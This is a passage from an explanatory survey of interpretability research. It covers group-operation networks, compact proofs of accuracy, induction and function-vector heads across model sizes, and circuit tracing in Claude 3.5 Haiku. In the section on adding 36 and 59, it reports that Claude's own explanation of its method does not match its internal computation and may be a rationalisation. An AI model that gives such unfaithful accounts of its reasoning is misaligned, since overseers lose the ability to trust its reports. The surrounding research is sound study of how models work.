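Researchers have also disagreed about what a single network does, when they moved from clock addition to the more general problem of combining operations in a mathematical group. A group is a set of operations in which doing one after another always has the same effect as some single operation in the set. Turning a clock's hand by 7 hours and then by 8 has the same effect as turning it by 3. Rearranging five cards works the same way, with 120 possible rearrangements in place of 12 turns. A network that learns this group receives two rearrangements and has to output the single one with the same effect as doing both.

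Chughtai, Chan and Nanda noted in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) that the wave calculation is specific to modular addition. They proposed that, for groups in general, the network turns each rearrangement into a matrix, a square table of numbers, and multiplies the two matrices. The turns of a clock are a simple case of this. In 2024 Stander and colleagues studied the same task and the same kind of network, and argued that the network works by elimination. In their account, each neuron checks something like whether the combined rearrangement moves the second card to the fifth place. If it doesn't, the neuron raises the scores of all the rearrangements that don't move the card there.

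In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) concluded that both teams had described the neurons correctly but had not explained how they work together. In their account, the weights represent a small set of points arranged symmetrically in space. For five cards, there can be five points, evenly spaced on a sphere in four dimensions. Rearranging the cards makes the points trade places. A neuron built from such points has the properties both earlier teams found. As on the clock, a candidate answer's score depends only on how it differs from the right answer.

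This account also explained why networks learn one type of four-by-four matrix much more often than another of the same size, which had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. Wu and colleagues calculated that the common type needs at least 25 neurons and the rare one at least 100.

The dispute also showed a weakness of ablation and similar experiments. Stander and colleagues had intervened in their networks to test the elimination account, and the results were consistent with it. Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on a network where they knew the account was wrong, and the results were again consistent with it. Such tests can therefore show that an explanation is probably wrong, but an explanation that passes them may still be wrong or badly incomplete.

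### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

Wu and colleagues used a stricter test, which Gross, Agrawal and colleagues had developed a few months earlier in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). It measures how good an explanation of a network is by how much it helps to prove the network's accuracy. Suppose someone wants to prove that a network gives the right answer for at least 95% of inputs. They can run it on every input, which takes a lot of computing but no understanding of the network. If they know how the network works, they may be able to show that one input is the hardest of a large group, and then check only that one. A better explanation should therefore allow a shorter proof, or a proof of the same length that guarantees higher accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which sets standards for judging explanations of networks,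 recommends the method as a test of both accuracy and simplicity.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average the networks were right 99.92% of the time, and all worked in much the same way. Attention gives larger numbers more weight, about 3.4 times as much for each step up, and the rest of the network copies the number with the most weight.

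For a network that did exactly this and nothing else, the hardest inputs would be ones like 10, 9, 9, 9. The 10 gets 3.4 times as much weight as each 9, so it has 53% of the total and the three 9s together have 47%. If the 10 wins here, it must also win against any other three numbers below 10, so one check replaces 1,000. Only the differences between the numbers matter, so the same check also covers every other largest number.

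Real networks only roughly match this description, and wherever they depart from it, a proof has to assume the worst. The researchers devised 102 kinds of proof that used the explanation to different degrees. These are four of them:

| How the proof works | Approximate number of operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on all 16.8 million inputs | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
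| Treat the network's parts separately and check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the fact that larger numbers get more weight | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a method for estimating sums more precisely | 2 million | 34.9% |

Using a modest amount of the explanation made the proof about four million times shorter and lowered the accuracy it guaranteed by less than five percentage points. Using more of it made the proof another 16 times shorter, but the guaranteed accuracy fell by 25 points, although the networks were no less accurate. The explanation was broadly correct but left some details unspecified, and those gaps weakened the guarantee. Proofs of the same length tended to guarantee higher accuracy for networks that more closely fitted the "larger numbers get more weight" part of the explanation.

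The copying part was hard to compress. The researchers could see that the networks copied numbers correctly, but did not understand how the networks passed 64 different values through a channel only 32 numbers wide. They found no efficient way to avoid multiplying out the full tables of weights when proving that the copying works.

The researchers had even more trouble with small errors that follow no pattern. The network calculates its attention weights by multiplying four tables of numbers, each of which nearly matches a simple pattern. If each of four numbers could be up to 10% too high, their product could be up to 46% too high, and a proof has to allow for that unless something rules it out. In the real networks the errors hardly build up, but nobody could say why. When the researchers simplified each table separately, the worst case was so much larger than the true error that the proof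 guaranteed nothing. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small, and suggest settling for arguments about what typically happens.

Gross and colleagues also estimated how many numbers each proof has to take as bare facts about the network. The proof that runs every input takes about a billion, and the proofs that use most of the explanation still take between 4,000 and 8,000. The whole network has only about 8,300 weights, going by its dimensions. "It looks for the largest number and copies it" is a good human-sized explanation, but by this measure it leaves most of the network's detail unexplained.

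The method worked better on the networks that rearrange cards. A network that exactly follows the account by Wu and colleagues will treat all 14,400 pairs of rearrangements alike, so a proof can check one pair and then bound how far the real network departs from the ideal. Across 100 trained networks, this took about a third of the time needed to run every pair, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them. For about half it guaranteed nothing. Many of these departed from the account, for example because some of the expected neurons were missing. Wu and colleagues therefore claim to understand only about half of their networks, so the dispute is partly resolved. The proof they built from the elimination account guaranteed nothing for any network.

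That failure doesn't show that the elimination account is false. People have to translate an explanation into a proof, and a wasteful translation may weaken the guarantee. A short proof with a strong guarantee is still good evidence for an explanation. Wu and colleagues also report that a team led by Chun Hei Yip has applied similar reasoning to networks that add on a clock. Yip's team found a pattern in how the neurons combine, and used it to prove a limit on the network's error with much less work than running every sum.

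### Small systems that may have no explanation

The scientist Stephen Wolfram doubts that most trained systems contain procedures like the Clock. His 2024 essay *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* replaces networks with much simpler systems that can still learn. One is a grid of black and white cells that starts with a single black cell in the top row. Each cell further down gets its colour from the three nearest cells in the row above, according to one of two fixed rules. Training decides which rule applies to each cell.

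In one task, the black pattern had to last for exactly 50 rows and then die out. Wolfram changed the rule at one random place at a time and kept the change unless it made the result worse. This nearly always worked, but most of the successful grids had no visible plan. Wolfram writes that training finds a wild computation that "just happens to achieve the right results". A person can easily design a grid that succeeds with the second rule in just one well-chosen place, but training normally doesn't find that design.

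Wolfram attributes this to computational irreducibility, which means that many processes can't be predicted any faster than by running them. He expects researchers to find "limited pockets" where a shortcut exists, but no "general narrative explanation" of how trained systems work. The Clock could be one of these pockets.

If he is right about the grids, they are a problem for Søgaard's hypothesis that no small model is inference-opaque. The pattern can widen by only one cell on each side per row, so 50 rows contain at most 2,500 cells that matter. A patient person could work through them in under an hour. They would then know exactly how the pattern died out after row 50, but their only explanation for why it didn't die out after row 49 would be that the rules happened to work out that way.

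Wolfram bases this judgement largely on pictures of the grids, in which he sees no mechanism. A failed search for a short proof would be stronger evidence, though even that could not rule out an explanation nobody had thought of. The addition network's weights also look meaningless until someone breaks them down into waves.

There are also reasons to expect an understandable procedure in the addition network but not in the grids. Clock addition has a regular structure, and a network that has seen only 30% of the questions must use that structure to answer the rest. The grids had to produce a pattern lasting exactly 50 rows, always starting from the same black cell, so they had no new cases to get right. Weight decay also favoured the clock procedure, which needed smaller weights than memorised answers did. Wolfram kept any change that did no harm, so nothing in the grids' training favoured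 a simple solution over a complicated one.

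## A copying mechanism followed from small language models to large ones

The clock network's procedure takes about 40 steps to follow. People don't need a neural network to add hours, so explaining this one is worthwhile mainly if it helps them understand the networks they do use, which can have thousands or millions of times as many weights. Researchers who study small networks often hear the objection that there is no proof any of their findings apply to large language models.

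### Mice and dominoes

They reply that engineers, unlike bridge designers, leave a network's mechanism to training and have to discover afterwards how it works. Natural scientists also study things they didn't design, and they seldom start with the most complicated ones. A small network trained on a known task gives researchers the kind of control Mendel had over his peas. They can check whether it has learned the task's natural structure or found a shortcut, and whether a second training run leads to the same procedure.

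Laboratory mice offer another comparison. About 30 years ago, the cancer researcher Judah Folkman discovered two drugs that cured tumours in mice by stopping the growth of blood vessels. When a reporter asked what this meant for cancer research, he replied that he could probably help any patient who was a mouse. Many treatments that work in mice fail in people, but doctors now treat human patients with drugs that work in the same way as Folkman's.

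On this view, a finding about a small network is a hypothesis about large ones that researchers still have to test, and some of these hypotheses will fail. The methods may carry over even when the findings don't. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, makes a similar case for toy models of the brain. It cites a method for disabling several parts of a network at once, which researchers later applied to a model with 56 billion parameters. It also concedes that some features appear only at scale, such as successive layers of a deep image network representing edges, then shapes, then objects.

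A more ambitious argument proceeds from small networks to large ones, one size at a time. If people fully understand a very small network, and understanding a network of any size always enables them to understand the next size up, then they can eventually understand every network. Mathematicians prove many theorems this way, but they have to prove both the starting case and the step from each case to the next. The clock network is at best a starting case, and even a complete explanation of it doesn't show whether the step holds.

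The step also has to be very reliable. Going from the clock network's 226,000 weights to a language model's 13 billion takes about 16 doublings. If 90% of an explanation survived each doubling and nobody added anything new, less than a fifth would be left.

### Do different networks learn the same things?

Both arguments would be much stronger if networks of different sizes and designs tended to learn the same parts. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposed that they do, as one of three deliberately speculative claims. The first is that networks are made of features people can understand. The second is that weights connect these features into circuits people can also understand. The third, known as universality, is that similar features and circuits form in different models trained on different tasks.

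Olah and colleagues' best example is the curve detector, a unit in an image-recognition network that responds to curved edges at a particular angle. They showed that these units respond to drawn curves as well as to curves in photographs. They also worked out from the weights how the units detect curves, then set weights by hand that largely reproduced the procedure. They found curve detectors in four image networks of different designs, along with a less obvious feature that responds where fine detail meets a smooth area.

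Two features in four networks is not much evidence for a claim about all networks, and Olah and colleagues call it "anecdotal". They also warn that two units can respond to the same pictures but detect different things. For example, a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies would agree on most photographs of dogs.

They think research on circuits would still have a point if universality turned out to be false, but it would have to change. They compare it to biology in a world where every species had completely different cells. Biologists there would have little reason to study cells in general, and might study only a few important species. Neural network researchers would likewise have to pick a few models that matter to society and hope that companies stopped replacing them every year.

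Curve detectors are in the early layers of image networks, which do much the same job whatever the network's size. Researchers ran a harder test when they explained a mechanism in a tiny language model and then looked for it in much larger ones.

### How an induction head works

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its basic task is to predict the next token. Most language models are transformers, like the clock network. Their attention units, called heads, bring information from earlier tokens to the current one.

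An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. The name refers to inductive reasoning (if B followed A before, it will probably do so again), not to mathematical induction.

Suppose the text so far is "lamp river seven coat lamp". These words have no sensible continuation, so the model can't rely on anything it knows about English. But "river" followed "lamp" the first time, so it is a good guess now. Two heads in different layers produce this guess together. The first marks each word with the word before it:

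| Position | Word | Mark left by the first head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | lamp | none |
| 2 | river | comes after "lamp" |
| 3 | seven | comes after "river" |
| 4 | coat | comes after "seven" |
| 5 | lamp | comes after "coat" |

The second head, the induction head, compares the current word, "lamp", with all the marks. The mark at position 2 matches, so the head copies the word there, "river", by raising its score as the next word.

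To compare the marks, the head scores each position on how well its mark matches, raises e (about 2.718) to the power of that score, and divides the result by the total for all positions. This gives each position's share of the attention. If position 2 scores 5 and the other four score 0, position 2 gets 148 ÷ (148 + 4), or 97% of the attention, so the head copies almost entirely "river".

This explanation is short enough to hold in mind, and it works for any words, including sequences that have never occurred before. It also shows why a model with only one layer can't copy this way. The second head needs the first head's marks, and heads in the same layer work at the same time.

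The starting case for the domino argument is therefore fairly secure. Researchers at Anthropic had traced the mechanism in the weights of a two-layer transformer that had attention but not the layers of neurons found in most language models. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, have since explained how training can produce it. They proved that, for a minimal task and a modified transformer, 19 numbers are enough to describe how the weights change during training. In their experiments, only three of the 19 accounted for the appearance of the induction head. The time the head takes to appear grows with the square of the input length, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the time.

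### A sudden change in 34 models

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, looked for the same mechanism in 34 language models, the largest with 13 billion parameters. They asked whether induction heads cause most in-context learning, which is a model's ability to use the text it is given without changing its weights.

They measured this by comparing the model's loss on the 50th token of a text with its loss on the 500th. A model that makes good use of the preceding text should predict the later token better. Early in training the difference was less than 0.15. After somewhere between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, it rose abruptly to about 0.4 and stayed there. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the right token, so a difference of 0.4 means this probability is typically about 1.5 times higher at the 500th token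 than at the 50th.

Induction heads formed in the same window, except in the one-layer model, where neither change happened. The models' predictions also changed as one would expect if they had begun to copy. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, they became better at completing "Dursleys" after it had appeared once, and worse at predicting "Potter" the first time it followed "Mrs", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

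Two changes that happen at the same time might still have a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues altered the design of some models to let a head use the previous token without help from an earlier head. One-layer models then showed the abrupt improvement too, and two-layer models showed it sooner. They also switched off heads one at a time in the small models and found that almost all the in-context learning in the attention-only ones depended on induction heads.

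Their own ratings of the evidence show how it weakens as the models get larger:

| Claim | Small models, attention only | Small models with neuron layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads cause some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads cause most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

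### Why the evidence was weaker for large models

Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their main series of larger models. Even in small models, neuron layers make ablations harder to interpret, because switching off a head also disturbs whatever the neurons do with its output. Neuron layers also make it much harder to read the mechanism from the weights, and the researchers could not do so for models that have them.

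The timing was also less precise for the large models. The researchers saved 200 snapshots of each small model during training but only about 15 of each large one, with the amount of training roughly doubling between snapshots. The window from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens is a single doubling, so it can contain only one or two snapshots, and two changes that happened well apart within it could look simultaneous.

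Another possible cause, according to Olsson and colleagues, is that models at this point in training are learning a general ability to combine heads from different layers. Induction heads would then be only one of several mechanisms to appear, and larger models, which have more heads, would have room for more of the others.

Some heads in the largest model seem to match meanings, where the simple mechanism matches exact words. One passed the standard test for induction heads, which uses repeated random tokens, but also matched words across English, French and German versions of a sentence. Another handled lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depended on whether the first word was a month or a colour and whether the second was an animal or a fruit. At each new line, it gave about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the same type. But the researchers could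 not work out how these heads match meanings, and a handful of examples doesn't show how much of the model's learning depends on them.

In large models, then, "induction head" refers to a behaviour, and the mechanism behind it may vary. Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a different mechanism in GPT-2, an older language model from OpenAI. In the example above, the earlier head would find the first "lamp" and pass on its position, 1, and the later head would add one and copy the word at position 2. This would give the same prediction by a different procedure, as with the Clock and the Pizza.

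For the claim about most in-context learning in large models, Olsson and colleagues therefore rely partly on continuity, which is close to the domino argument. All the models with more than one layer go through the same abrupt change and end up with about the same score. If the mechanism changed at some size, they would expect a measurement to show it, and none does. They add that extrapolating over such a range of sizes requires caution.

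### Learning a task from examples

Later studies confirm that induction heads are common. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found strong ones in all eight small open models it examined. The best head in each model scored between 0.87 and 0.98, whereas a random head would score about 0.01. But copying also depends on other parts of the network. In a model with 70 million parameters, switching off the best induction head lowered a copying score by 1.41, while switching off the neuron layer next to it lowered the score by 2.16.

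*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the role of induction heads may change with model size. When the researchers switched off all the induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted artificial sequences no better than chance. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse than before but still better than chance, so something else in the model was also contributing to its predictions.

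The clearest evidence of a change comes from in-context learning in another sense, working out a task from examples in the prompt. Given "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Egypt:", a good model answers "Cairo". An induction head is little help here, because "Egypt" hasn't appeared before and "Cairo" isn't in the prompt. The model has to work out that the task is to name capitals, and then use what it learned about Egypt in training.

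Other researchers had found heads that seem to carry this kind of information about the task, and called them function-vector heads. The test for one goes as follows:

1. Run the model on many prompts about capitals and record the head's average output.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, as in "France: Tokyo, Japan: Paris, Egypt:", so that they no longer show what the task is.
3. Replace the head's output on the shuffled prompt with its average from the first step, and measure how much more probable "Cairo" becomes.

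If the probability rises a lot, the head's output must contain something like "name the capital", since the shuffled examples don't show it.

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared the two kinds of head in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They gave each model ten examples of a task and then a new case, and measured how often it answered correctly as they switched off more and more heads.

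In the first experiment, switching off induction heads reduced accuracy more than switching off random heads, but less than switching off function-vector heads. Heads that score high on one test also tend to score fairly high on the other, so some of the heads the researchers switched off did both jobs. They repeated the experiment but left the top 2% of function-vector heads on. In models with more than a billion parameters, switching off induction heads then reduced accuracy about as little as switching off random ones. When they instead left the top induction heads on, switching off function-vector heads still clearly reduced accuracy.

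The difference grew with model size. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two kinds of head mattered about equally. A researcher who had studied only that model would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the larger ones. Yin and Steinhardt say their results challenge strong versions of universality.

They also explain why nobody had noticed the change. Olsson and colleagues' measure was the loss on the 50th token minus the loss on the 500th. On this measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with over 345 million parameters, though the gap narrowed as the models grew. Ordinary text contains a lot of repetition, so the measure mainly reflects copying. Its score stayed the same from small models to large ones, but it could not have shown a change in how models learn tasks from examples.

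Olsson and colleagues had noted both meanings of in-context learning and said which one they were measuring. Their finding about copying therefore still holds, but it doesn't extend to learning from examples. One new result also fits poorly with theirs. In models with fewer than 160 million parameters, switching off either kind of head affected their measure no more than switching off random heads, whereas Olsson and colleagues had found large effects in small models. The new experiment left on the heads that do both jobs, which may explain some of the difference.

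### Is copying a stage on the way?

Copying might still matter in large models if, as Yin and Steinhardt suggest, it is a stepping stone to the more complex mechanism of function-vector heads. In the models whose training they could follow, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads started out as induction heads, and the researchers found none that changed in the other direction. If they are right, someone who wanted to explain function-vector heads would do well to start with induction heads, and that would support building up from small models.

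They proposed testing this by interfering with induction heads during training. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) did something close to this in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*. They trained a billion-parameter model in the usual way and another whose loss excluded tokens that an induction head could predict. When "Mrs Dursley" appears for the second time in a text, for example, predicting "Dursley" does not lower the second model's loss. The exclusion covered 31.7% of the tokens.

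The change suppressed induction heads. In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 heads scored above 80% on the test for them at some point, but only one did in the altered model. At the end of training, the altered model was 66% less accurate than the ordinary one at continuing repeated random sequences. To check whether this was just because it had learned from fewer tokens, the researchers trained a third model with the same number of tokens removed at random. After 5,000 steps, the third model copied with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for the altered one.

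The researchers then gave the ordinary and altered models 34 tasks, such as naming capitals, where the answer isn't meant to be copied from the prompt. The ordinary model got 20.6% right on average and the altered one 19.5%. Some of these tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one may be among the examples in the prompt. When the researchers removed the cases where it was, the ordinary model fell to 15.1% and the altered one rose to 22.1%. Part of the ordinary model's earlier score had therefore come from copying. Both models began to learn these tasks at about the same point in training, and function-vector heads still formed in the altered one.

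So a model can learn from examples without first going through a burst of strong induction heads, at least at this size. Şahin and colleagues reduced copying but did not eliminate it, so a weak or brief form of it may still have helped. Their main results come from one training run of each kind, though a comparison at 2.8 billion parameters and two further runs showed similar trends. Both models did poorly on many of the tasks, and larger models might learn them differently.

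### A large network made from a small one

For most large models, the domino argument depends on the assumption that the large network resembles a small one, because each network is trained from random weights. Depth growing is an exception, because it builds the large network from a small one. Engineers train a shallow network, duplicate some of its layers, train the deeper network for a while, and repeat. The method reduces the computing needed for training, by about 26% in one case with 3 billion parameters.

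In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) grew language models by starting with four layers and adding four at a time, up to 36 in the largest model. They traced that model's strong induction heads back through training and found that most descended from heads that were already strong induction heads in the early, shallow stages. Someone who had explained those heads in the shallow network would have had a good idea of where to look in the deep one and what to look for.

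The researchers compared this model with an ordinary one of the same depth, trained on the same 100 billion tokens. Switching off induction heads did more damage to the grown model than to the ordinary one, both in predicting later tokens and in learning from examples. The same was true of a third model that ran some of its layers twice. Function-vector heads remained important in all three models.

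The importance of induction heads therefore depends on how engineers build a model as well as on its size. Growing networks from smaller ones could help people explain them step by step, since some of what people know about the smaller network seems to remain true of the larger one. But the copied layers continue training separately after each duplication, and a head that keeps its old behaviour may acquire a new role. Kapl and colleagues traced one kind of head, and the rest of the network may be harder to trace back to the smaller model.

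### Multiple-choice answers in a model with 70 billion parameters

Researchers can also skip the intermediate sizes and apply the methods directly to a large model. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) did this with Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, more than five times as many as the largest model Olsson and colleagues studied.

The researchers studied only how Chinchilla selects the letter for a multiple-choice answer once it has identified the answer itself. For example, if the question is to name the capital of Egypt and the options are A for Lima, B for Oslo, C for Cairo and D for Rome, how does the model get from Cairo to the letter C?

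The researchers used three methods developed on smaller models. One calculates how much each part of the network adds to the score of each possible answer. Another shows which earlier tokens each head attends to. The third, activation patching, swaps internal numbers between runs, as Du did with Leela Zero. All three worked on Chinchilla without difficulty. With them, the researchers found a small set of heads and neuron layers that produce the answer, including some they call "correct letter" heads.

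These heads appeared to use a feature for an item's position in a list. On this account, the model represents Cairo as the third option, and the heads select the third label. The researchers could also greatly simplify the heads' calculations without losing performance on ordinary questions.

If the explanation were complete, it should still work when A, B, C and D are replaced with other labels, such as Q, F, T and K, where T is the third label. When the researchers tested it on questions that included random labels, it accounted for only part of what the heads did. The heads must also use something else, perhaps the letters themselves.

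The study is encouraging about methods, because tools tried out on small models also produced definite findings in a model with 70 billion parameters. That was far from obvious in advance. But the study gives little support to the domino argument, because the researchers did not find the "correct letter" heads by understanding a smaller model first. Even after finding these heads, they could explain only part of a very simple skill, choosing a letter when the answer is already known.

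### How much of the step holds

The induction head is the mechanism that has held up best. Researchers worked out a three-step explanation of it in a two-layer model, and heads that behave as the explanation predicts appear in models many thousands of times larger. This is evidence against the view that no part of a large network can be understood. However, researchers have checked the behaviour in large models much more thoroughly than the weights behind it, and evidence from GPT-2 suggests that the same behaviour can have more than one cause.

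In small models, induction heads seemed to account for nearly all in-context learning, but in larger ones, learning from examples depends mainly on function-vector heads. Many of these begin as induction heads, but an explanation of copying doesn't cover how a head represents a task such as "name the capital". Researchers had to discover that separately, by studying models large enough to do the task well.

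The explanation also covers only a small part of a large model. Yin and Steinhardt studied 12 models, including a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters and 1,024 heads. They count the top 2% of heads as induction heads, which is about 20 in this model. Explaining those 20 completely would still leave about 1,000 heads and 32 neuron layers unexplained.

The domino argument therefore fails as a proof, because understanding the model with 70 million parameters did not show anyone what mattered in the model with 7 billion, and would have misled anyone who relied on it. The comparison with mice holds up much better. Work on small models supplied a true hypothesis about copying, a false one about learning from examples, and most of the methods that later researchers used to find out which was true. Olah and colleagues allowed for such a result in 2020, when they wrote that some lessons might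 transfer between models while researchers would have to learn others from scratch. Nobody can yet say in advance which lessons will transfer, so anyone who wants to explain a large model's answer has to examine that model.

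## Tracing single answers inside a commercial language model

Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model, in October 2024, and its researchers later traced how the model produced single answers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a range of prompts. The researchers aimed to explain one answer at a time, not the whole model. If even the explanation of one answer is too long for a person to follow, the case for accepting opacity becomes much stronger.

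### Why single neurons mislead

Checking what each neuron responds to seldom reveals the features in a language model, because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. Researchers think one cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. The network then has to spread each feature over many neurons, so each neuron takes part in many features.

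Suppose a network has only two neurons, whose activity can be positive or negative, but must represent three features: Texas, tennis and apologies. It can give each feature its own pair of activities, one per neuron, such as (1, 0) for Texas, (−0.5, 0.87) for tennis and (−0.5, −0.87) for apologies. These pairs can be drawn as three arrows spaced at equal angles. To read off a feature, a later part of the network multiplies each neuron's activity by the feature's number for that neuron, adds the results, and replaces a negative total with zero.

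| What the text is about | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Texas reading | Tennis reading | Apology reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tennis | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| An apology | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Texas and tennis | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network recovers any single feature perfectly when it occurs alone. Two at once come out at half strength, and all three cancel out, so this arrangement works only if the features seldom occur together. Someone who looked only at neuron 1 would correctly find that it rises for Texas and falls equally for tennis and apologies, but no sensible label fits that pattern.

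Researchers don't know the three combinations in advance. To find them, they train a second, simpler network called a sparse dictionary, which has many more units than the original has neurons. It has to rebuild the original's activity from its own units, and training tries to make this total as small as possible:

total = rebuilding error + λ × activity of the units

The constant λ sets how strongly training discourages the use of many units. The dictionary could rebuild (−0.5, 0.87) from two units, one for each neuron, with a total activity of 1.37, or from a single unit for tennis, with an activity of 1. Training favours the single unit because its total activity is smaller.

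The method assumes that features add up in this simple way and that few are active at once. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that anyone who uses a sparse dictionary is committed to these assumptions, even if they think their results come from the data alone.

### From features to a graph

Ameisen and colleagues use a variant of the dictionary that replaces the neuron layers instead of only describing their activity. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about a hundred are active at each token. Researchers label a feature by reading passages that activate it. They combine the features with Claude's own attention heads to form a substitute for Claude, which they call the replacement model.

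They then trace one answer as follows:

1. Run Claude on the prompt, record where each attention head looks, and keep those attention patterns fixed.
2. Put the features in place of the neurons, and add a correction wherever the features fail to reproduce the original activity.
3. Calculate how much each active feature adds to each later one by multiplying its activity by the weight between them. A feature with an activity of 2 and a weight of 0.3 adds 0.6.
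4. Work back from the answer and remove everything that contributed little.
5. Group the remaining features that play similar roles.
6. Change those groups inside Claude itself and see whether the answer changes as expected.

The third step produces an attribution graph, a diagram in which features are points and their effects on one another are lines. Even a short prompt can produce millions of lines. Removing the minor ones typically cuts the number of points to a tenth and reduces the behaviour explained by a fifth. That still leaves hundreds of points and tens of thousands of lines, and reading 30,000 lines at one per second would take more than eight hours.

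The graph becomes an explanation a person can hold in mind only in the fifth step, when researchers sort its features by hand into perhaps a dozen groups. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the sorting, but no automatic method could produce all the groupings they needed. Lindsey and colleagues describe the resulting diagrams as "subjectively determined simplifications", so the tests on Claude itself matter a great deal.

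### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Given the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude answers "Austin". It could have got there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. It could also have memorised a similar sentence from its training data, and the answer would be the same.

In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate others that make Claude more likely to name a capital. The Texas features and these capital-naming features then activate features for saying "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues also found a shortcut alongside this two-step route, so Claude seems to use both.

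They tested the two-step route by changing the features inside Claude:

| Change | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|
| Suppress the Dallas features | Claude names the capitals of other states |
| Suppress the features for naming a capital | Claude gives an answer that is not a capital |
| Replace the Texas features with California features | Claude answers "Sacramento" |

The researchers found the California features by running the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. The replacement is the most convincing test, because California features should not produce the capital of California if Claude had only memorised a sentence about Dallas. When the researchers substituted places that are not American states, they sometimes had to make the new features much stronger before the answer changed, so the explanation seems to fit states better than other places.

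Some agreement between the graph and the tests is automatic. When the researchers change a feature, they hold the activity in a range of layers fixed, so the effects within that range have to match the graph. They therefore give most weight to changes in Claude's final answer, which could easily have differed from what the graph predicted.

### 36 + 59

Most people learn to add 36 and 59 by adding 6 and 9, writing down the 5 and carrying the 1. Ameisen and colleagues found that Claude works out the sum along several paths at once. On one path, features for the approximate size of each number activate a feature for a total of about 92. On another, features for the last digits activate a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9", which activates a feature for totals ending in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is Claude's answer.

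The feature for the pair of digits may look unnecessary. Claude could apparently go straight from the two numbers to a feature for totals ending in 5. But a single feature can't do that, because it only adds up its inputs and becomes active if the result is above zero. Take a smaller case, a feature meant to respond only when the total is 5. Let p₁ and p₂ be what it receives when the first number is 1 or 2, and q₃ and q₄ what it receives when the second is 3 or 4. It has to respond to 1 + 4 and to 2 + 3:

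p₁ + q₄ > 0 and p₂ + q₃ > 0

Adding these and changing the order gives:

(p₁ + q₃) + (p₂ + q₄) > 0

At least one of the two brackets must be positive, so the feature also responds to 1 + 3 or to 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. Claude therefore needs an intermediate step, and it uses something like a table of digit pairs.

Finding the last digit of a sum is the same task as adding on a clock with ten hours, but Claude probably does it differently from the small network trained on clock addition. The small network used angles, whereas the researchers describe Claude's features as a lookup table.

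To test the routes, the researchers suppressed the feature for the 6 in 36. Claude then confidently answered 98, as if it had kept the approximate total but added 9 to 9 to get the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the feature for the 9 should produce 92, since 6 and 6 make 12, but Claude answered 91. The routes can be changed separately, but the explanation doesn't predict the exact result of every change. The researchers warn against reading too much into the 98.

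Claude's own account of how it adds numbers doesn't match these routes. Claude may have learned to describe addition from people's written explanations, and to do addition by being rewarded for correct predictions. Nothing in that training would force the description to match the method, so the account can be a rationalisation, like written reasoning that leaves out a hint the model used.

### What the graphs leave out

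Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from those successes, and even in these examples the explanations cover only a small fraction of what the model does. In another example, Claude wrote a rhyming couplet, and features for the rhyming word "rabbit" were active before it began the second line. They found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, Claude may not have planned ahead, or the dictionary may have lacked the right features.

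The graphs also don't explain attention. They show what information an attention head moved from one word to another, but not why it attended to the source word. This can leave out an important part of how the model reached its answer. Ameisen and colleagues had a smaller model complete the abbreviation of an invented name, the National Digital Analytics Group, starting from "N". The model correctly added "DAG". In the graph, the word "National" had almost no influence, although the model had to account for its initial already being there. The researchers suspect the word mainly affected where the heads attended, which their method treats as given.

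The features also leave a gap. The corrections in the second step make the replacement model's output match the original's exactly, so the match is not evidence that the two work the same way. Nobody can interpret the corrections. In the smaller model, Ameisen and colleagues ran the features without the corrections on prompts where the original had been right but not very confident. The most likely next token matched the original's in only half the cases.

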